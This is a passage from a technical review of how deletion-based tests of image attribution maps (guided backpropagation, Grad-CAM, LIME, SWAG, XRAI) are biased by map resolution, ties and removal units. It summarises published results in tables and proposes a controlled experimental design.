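| Evidence | Pixels | Cells it touches | Deletion score, perfect pixel map | Deletion score, perfect 7 × 7 map |
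|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot inside one cell | 256 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| The same spot where four cells meet | 256 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Thin outline of an object | 500 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.147 |

Deleting pixels in the order given by the pixel map removes the outline after 1% of the image is deleted. With the 7 by 7 map, removing the whole outline means deleting 16 cells, about a third of the image.

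On ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues found a gap of 0.109 between guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Low resolution would put Grad-CAM's coarse map at a disadvantage much smaller than that if the network relied on a compact spot, and larger if it relied on an outline. Low resolution could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if the network relies on fine structure spread over much of the object. Specks along the same outline would also disturb a network that did not rely on it, so these estimates can't show whether the gap comes from reliance on the outline or from the disturbance.

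### Ties can change the shape of the mask

Ties are another problem when a pixel-wise test is applied to a map with one score per region. With 50 superpixels, a LIME map gives about 1,000 pixels the same score, so the order in which they are removed depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. Breaking ties by position removes the region row by row from the top, while breaking them at random first removes pixels scattered across the region. The same LIME map can therefore produce a solid mask or a scattered one, and the scattered one should get the lower deletion score on a network like VGG-16.

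Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, measured the effect of ties among the lowest scores. They studied networks that predict angles and directions, and scored deletion by how far the predicted angle moves, so higher is better. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM tied 6% to 50% of the pixels at exactly zero. They compared two maps that differ only by a positive factor for each image, so the maps should rank the pixels identically. On 100 plant photographs, where the network predicts the time of day, the results differed only once 80% or 90% of the pixels were deleted, and then by less than 0.1 hours.

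These ties have little effect when a test removes the highest-ranked pixels first. They should matter even less in a classification test, because the class probability is usually close to zero by the time the test reaches the tied pixels. They would matter more in a test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, since it would start by removing up to half of the image in an arbitrary order.

How region scores are converted to pixel scores can matter more than ties do. On a gaze-estimation network, Bin Zaqy and Bent tried two versions of occlusion. One used 16-pixel patches and interpolated between their scores, and moved the prediction by 9.4° on average. The other used 32-pixel patches and spread each patch's score over all the pixels it covered, and moved the prediction by 11.0°. Patch size and the conversion method both changed, so either or both could have caused the improvement.

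In the same network, the choice of when to stop removing pixels can favour one resolution over the other. With 10% of the pixels removed, integrated gradients moved the prediction by 6.5° and a version of Grad-CAM moved it by 5.9°. With 20% removed, Grad-CAM had the larger effect, at 7.9° compared with 7.2° for integrated gradients.

### Removing whole superpixels

Removing whole regions can make the comparison more even, because every map then ranks the same pieces of the image. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019) did this over the ImageNet validation set in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*. They cut each image into superpixels, added up the absolute scores inside each one, and removed superpixels from the highest total down until the network misclassified the image. They measured the percentage of superpixels removed by that point, so lower is better. They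 then repeated the test from the lowest total up, where a higher percentage is better.

| Ranking | VGG-16, highest first | ResNet-50, highest first | VGG-16, lowest first | ResNet-50, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 40.5 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Vanilla gradient | 14.2 | 19.4 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| Last-layer activations | 12.6 | 17.7 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 14.8 | 65.8 | 71.8 |
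| Guided backpropagation | 11.4 | 14.9 | 66.6 | 72.0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 13.1 | 14.2 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 6.9 | 8.8 | 76.2 | 80.9 |

On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM perform about equally in both directions, whereas in the pixel-wise tests on this network, guided backpropagation was far ahead on deletion and Grad-CAM was far ahead on insertion. Both gaps probably disappeared because the two maps are now tested with the same kind of mask. The measures also differ, since a misclassification is a coarser event than a falling probability, but that difference is unlikely to have erased two large gaps in opposite directions.

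The result also supports guided backpropagation. When the same superpixels were removed in random order, 40.5% of them had to go, against 14.9% when they were ordered by guided scores, and the pattern of removal can't explain much of that difference. However, summed scores grow with superpixel size, so large superpixels tend to be removed first, and a ranking by size alone might also beat the random order. Hartley and colleagues did not include such a ranking. They also used sums for Grad-CAM, so this flaw affects the comparison between the two methods less.

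LIME leads partly because it estimates the effect of removing the same superpixels that the test removes. It loses this advantage when it uses few samples. The guided scores, which take one forward and one backward pass, did about as well as LIME with 50 to 75 samples.

The last-layer activations are a useful comparison because they contain no information about the class. On VGG-16 they score within half a percentage point of Grad-CAM when the highest-ranked superpixels are removed first. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, removing whole regions is evidently no better than removing pixels at revealing that a map lacks class information.

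Using the same removal units for both maps also doesn't fully compensate when one map is coarser than the units. In a video network that compresses 16 frames to 2 by its last convolutional layer, the deletion test had to remove 14.7% of the segments with Grad-CAM and 11.9% with guided backpropagation.

### Tiles the size of a Grad-CAM cell

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, switched to region removal to be fair to coarse maps. Their method is a relative of Grad-CAM, and they argue that pixel-level tests don't suit maps this coarse. All the methods they compared scored near zero on a measure that correlates pixel scores with changes in the output. Their replacement test averages a map within square tiles, blacks out the highest-scoring tiles over ten steps, and takes the area under the curve of the *drop* in class probability, so a higher score is better.

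Over twelve combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM averaged 0.614, Grad-CAM++ 0.604 and the new method 0.600. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class, averaged 0.582. The differences are small, and the comparison includes neither a pixel-level method nor a random ranking.

The tiles are 32 pixels wide for images of 224 pixels or more. At 224 pixels there are 49 tiles, one for each cell of ResNet-18's last feature maps. Averaging over these tiles removes almost nothing from a Grad-CAM map, but it would remove all differences between pixels within a tile from a guided map. If the tester kept the signs of the guided scores, positive and negative values along the same edge would also cancel. This test favours coarse maps about as clearly as the pixel-wise test favours fine ones. Caicedo and colleagues themselves write that no metric is neutral between methods and that scores for this family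 depend strongly on the granularity of the map.

Smaller tiles, such as the 8-pixel and 15-pixel patches that Binder and colleagues used, are a reasonable compromise.

### Averaging the guided scores over superpixels

The other way to even out the comparison is to keep the pixel-wise test and make the fine map coarser. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues built a region-level method this way in *SWAG*. They take each pixel's largest absolute guided backpropagation score across the three colour channels, then give every pixel the average score of its superpixel. With about 300 superpixels per image, each covers about 167 pixels. The deletion test sets 1,792 pixels to zero at each step, or ten to eleven superpixels, so tied scores within a superpixel affect only the last one in each step.

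The plain and averaged maps use the same backward pass, so any difference between their scores comes from the averaging. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the share of guided backpropagation's lead over Grad-CAM that disappears with averaging.

| Dataset and network | Guided backpropagation | Guided, averaged | XRAI | Grad-CAM | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
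| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.051 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 66% |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 55% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 30% |
| Dogs, VGG-16 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 75% |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.150 | 61% |
| Flowers, VGG-16 | 0.122 | 0.206 | 0.227 | 0.237 | 73% |
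| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.188 | 0.235 | 55% |

In seven of the eight cases, more than half of the lead disappears. The averaged map still beats Grad-CAM in all eight, but the remaining lead may be an effect of resolution. The averaged map has 300 superpixels, while a Grad-CAM map has 196 cells on VGG-16 and only 49 on ResNet-50. If resolution explains the remaining lead, more of the lead should survive on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, and it does on all four datasets. Hartley and colleagues also found that the deletion score kept improving as they increased the number of superpixels.

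XRAI is a similar hybrid built on integrated gradients. In the table, it never does worse than Grad-CAM, but it trails the averaged guided scores in seven of eight cases. Region-level maps that start from pixel scores can therefore do well on deletion, though none comes close to the unpooled guided map on ImageNet.

The outlines of the regions also affect the score. In a variant of SWAG, the superpixels follow the guided scores instead of the colours in the photograph, which lowers the deletion score on ResNet-50 from 0.119 to 0.095. The same change lowered LIME's score from 0.126 to 0.099, with 50 superpixels in both cases and no change in how LIME computed its weights. The new outlines may fit what the network uses, or they may make more damaging masks, with more ragged borders along the edges of the object. Ranking the redrawn superpixels at random would help to distinguish these explanations,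 but the controls in the paper all use ordinary superpixels.

### Random maps at three resolutions

As controls, Hartley and colleagues averaged other pixel scores over the same ordinary superpixels and repeated the deletion test on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, random noise scored 0.210, the vanilla gradient 0.190 and a Sobel edge detector 0.188, against 0.119 for the guided scores. The test deletes the same superpixels for all four maps, but in a different order. So at this scale guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to the network and does much better than the edge detector, while the vanilla gradient does no better than the edge detector.

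They also included a map of distances from a randomly chosen pixel, for which the deletion test removes one growing disc from a random place. Together with the random pixel map of Danese and colleagues, this gives three maps with no information about the network, at three resolutions. Combining the two studies is a little risky, but their scores for the four maps they share (LIME, RISE, Grad-CAM++ and the centre map) differ by at most 0.017.

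| Resolution | Random map, VGG-16 | Random map, ResNet-50 | Real map | Real map, VGG-16 | Real map, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.090 | 0.152 | Guided backpropagation | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| About 300 superpixels | 0.170 | 0.210 | Guided, averaged | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| One growing disc | 0.274 | 0.303 | Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |

A meaningless map scores twice as high on ResNet-50, and three times as high on VGG-16, when it marks a single disc instead of scattered pixels. Because the controls differ this much, raw deletion scores are a poor guide to which real map is better. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation scores 49% of its own control's score, the averaged version 57%, and Grad-CAM 47%. On VGG-16, the figures are 57%, 54% and 38%. Grad-CAM has the lowest, and therefore best, percentage on both networks.

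That ranking overrates Grad-CAM. The disc may start in a corner, while objects in ImageNet tend to be near the middle, so part of Grad-CAM's advantage over the disc comes only from favouring the centre. A disc that starts in the middle scored 0.177 on ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM's 0.142 is a much smaller improvement on that. A closer control would be 49 random numbers enlarged in the same way as a Grad-CAM map. Still, guided backpropagation leads on the raw score but not when the methods are compared with controls.

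### The same averaging helps in ROAR

Hartley and colleagues also ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on images of birds and dogs. ROAR retrains the network on masked images, and a lower area under the accuracy curve is again better.

| Map | Birds, deletion | Birds, ROAR | Dogs, deletion | Dogs, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.080 | 0.435 |
| Guided, averaged | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.123 | 0.320 |
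| Grad-CAM | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.344 |
| Centre | 0.168 | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.393 |

Averaging makes guided backpropagation's scores worse on deletion but much better on ROAR. Without averaging, it has the best deletion score in the table and, for dogs, the worst ROAR score, worse even than a map that always starts from the middle of the picture. The paper's explanation is that the gradients find important regions but are too precise to do well in ROAR. ROAR is also probably biased towards solid masks, which would produce the same pattern. Similarly, when Elliott and colleagues blurred a map, its deletion score worsened while its insertion score improved.

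### Comparing methods at the same layer

Fine and coarse maps differ in resolution and in how much of the network they explain. Guided backpropagation explains the whole network, from the class score down to the pixels. Grad-CAM explains only the part after the last convolutional layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele consider this a much easier task in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They ran the methods at the same layers of VGG11 and ResNet18: the input, the middle and the end of the convolutional part.

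Their main measure is localisation, not deletion. They join four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, explain one class, and compute the share of positive scores that falls on the photograph of that class. A perfect map gets 1 and an even spread gets 0.25. All the gradient-based methods did badly at the input, but at the last layer integrated gradients and the product of input and gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly at early layers.

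For the product, a short calculation shows why the gap closes. In a ResNet, only averaging and one linear layer come after the last feature maps. The derivative of the class score with respect to feature map $k$ is then the same number in every cell, $w_k/Z$, where $w_k$ is the weight of that feature map for the class and $Z$ the number of cells. Multiplying by the activations and adding up gives

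$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z} A^k_{ij},$$

which is the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU. The two methods are almost the same method at that layer.

Guided backpropagation gains nothing from being computed at the last feature maps of a ResNet. No ReLUs come after those maps, so it gives the plain gradient, which is the same in every cell and can't locate anything. Rao and colleagues report that guided backpropagation improves at later layers, but they don't report that it catches up with Grad-CAM. A same-layer comparison on a ResNet would have to use an earlier layer.

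They also tried the reverse, smoothing the input-level maps. On VGG11, integrated gradients smoothed with a 257-pixel window, more than half the width of the grid image, localised better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they agreed more about which images were easy. Averaging can thus reveal a good region map hidden in a noisy pixel map, as Kapishnikov and colleagues argued for XRAI.

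Smoothing the product of input and gradient helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a layer that centres the activations around zero. Rao and colleagues think that this centring effectively randomises the signs of the contributions, so averaging no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. They did not smooth guided backpropagation.

In their study, Grad-CAM has a weakness that its low resolution doesn't explain. In one design, they cut the connections between the class score and three of the four photographs, and put the same class in two opposite corners, so only one of the two could influence the score. Grad-CAM marked both because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map before weighting the map. The gradient-based methods marked almost nothing outside the connected photograph, since the derivative of the score with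 respect to the other photographs is exactly zero.

### A design that separates resolution from evidence

These studies each vary one thing. A fairer experiment would cross the resolution of the map with the removal unit on the same network and images, and give every combination a random control of the same shape:

1. Compute the guided and Grad-CAM maps, and average the absolute guided scores over the same 7 by 7 grid that Grad-CAM uses.
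2. Make random maps at both resolutions: one with an independent score for each pixel, and one with 49 random numbers enlarged like a Grad-CAM map.
3. Make a shuffled copy of the guided map by moving the scores around at random within each tile. It removes the same number of pixels from each tile at every step, but not the same pixels.
4. Run all the maps through a test that removes single pixels and through one that removes whole tiles.

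If the tile test averages scores over the same grid used to make the averaged guided map, the fine map and the averaged map rank the tiles identically. The crossed design then has three distinct conditions for guided backpropagation instead of four.

| Comparison | If guided backpropagation clearly wins | If it does not | Existing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Grad-CAM, single pixels removed | Better evidence, finer resolution or a more damaging mask | Fine resolution brings no advantage on this network | Clear wins in SWAG and in Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet test on ResNet-50, but near-ties or losses in some other studies |
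| With Grad-CAM, whole tiles removed | It picks better regions | The pixel-wise lead came from detail within the regions or from the mask | Roughly level in Hartley and colleagues' superpixel test |
| With a random ranking of the same regions | It finds regions that matter | The map has no information at this scale | A clear win with superpixels in both papers by Hartley's team |
| With its own shuffled copy, single pixels removed | The network reacts to those exact pixels | The fine detail adds nothing to the score | Not in any of the studies above |

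The shuffled copy is the most useful comparison to add, because the case for guided backpropagation over a region-level map rests on detail within regions, and no other control here isolates that detail. If the original map beat the shuffled copy, we still wouldn't know whether the exact pixels hold evidence or are only where the network is most sensitive. Repeating the comparison with interpolated fillings, or on an adversarially trained network, would help distinguish the two. Shuffling also breaks up lines of neighbouring pixels, so the copy's mask is slightly more scattered than the original's, which biases the comparison against guided backpropagation.

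### What a deletion score leaves out

A good region-level map can show which part of a photograph is *sufficient* for the prediction, whereas the deletion score measures how little damage is enough to change it. In the superpixel test, which removed the lowest-ranked superpixels first, the network still recognised the object after losing about 72% of them, with either the Grad-CAM or the guided ranking. A person can look at the remaining superpixels and judge whether they make sense, but can't judge one by one the some 500 specks that make up the first 1% of a guided map.

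Hartley and colleagues make this point with the term "cognitive chunks", the basic units in which a person takes in an explanation. They consider a single pixel too small a unit and a Grad-CAM cell often too large. Their evidence that regions are easier to read is thin, because they infer it from the popularity of Grad-CAM and LIME and did not test it on readers. But they did find that more superpixels always improved SWAG's deletion score, while its ability to locate the object began to decline after 200 to 300. Choosing the number of regions by deletion score alone would therefore lead to smaller and smaller regions, down to single pixels.

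A map can score well on deletion without covering much of the object. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* reports that its fine-grained method had by far the best deletion score on bird photographs but overlapped least with the birds' outlines (0.32, against 0.58 for Score-CAM). Yet its highest point fell on the bird in 89% of the images, compared with 54% for Score-CAM. The paper suggests that the network decides by small distinctive parts, which a map can mark without covering the whole bird. The fine-grained map may therefore be better for a biologist who wants to know which markings the network uses, while someone who wants to cut the bird out of the photograph needs the Score-CAM map, despite its worse deletion score.
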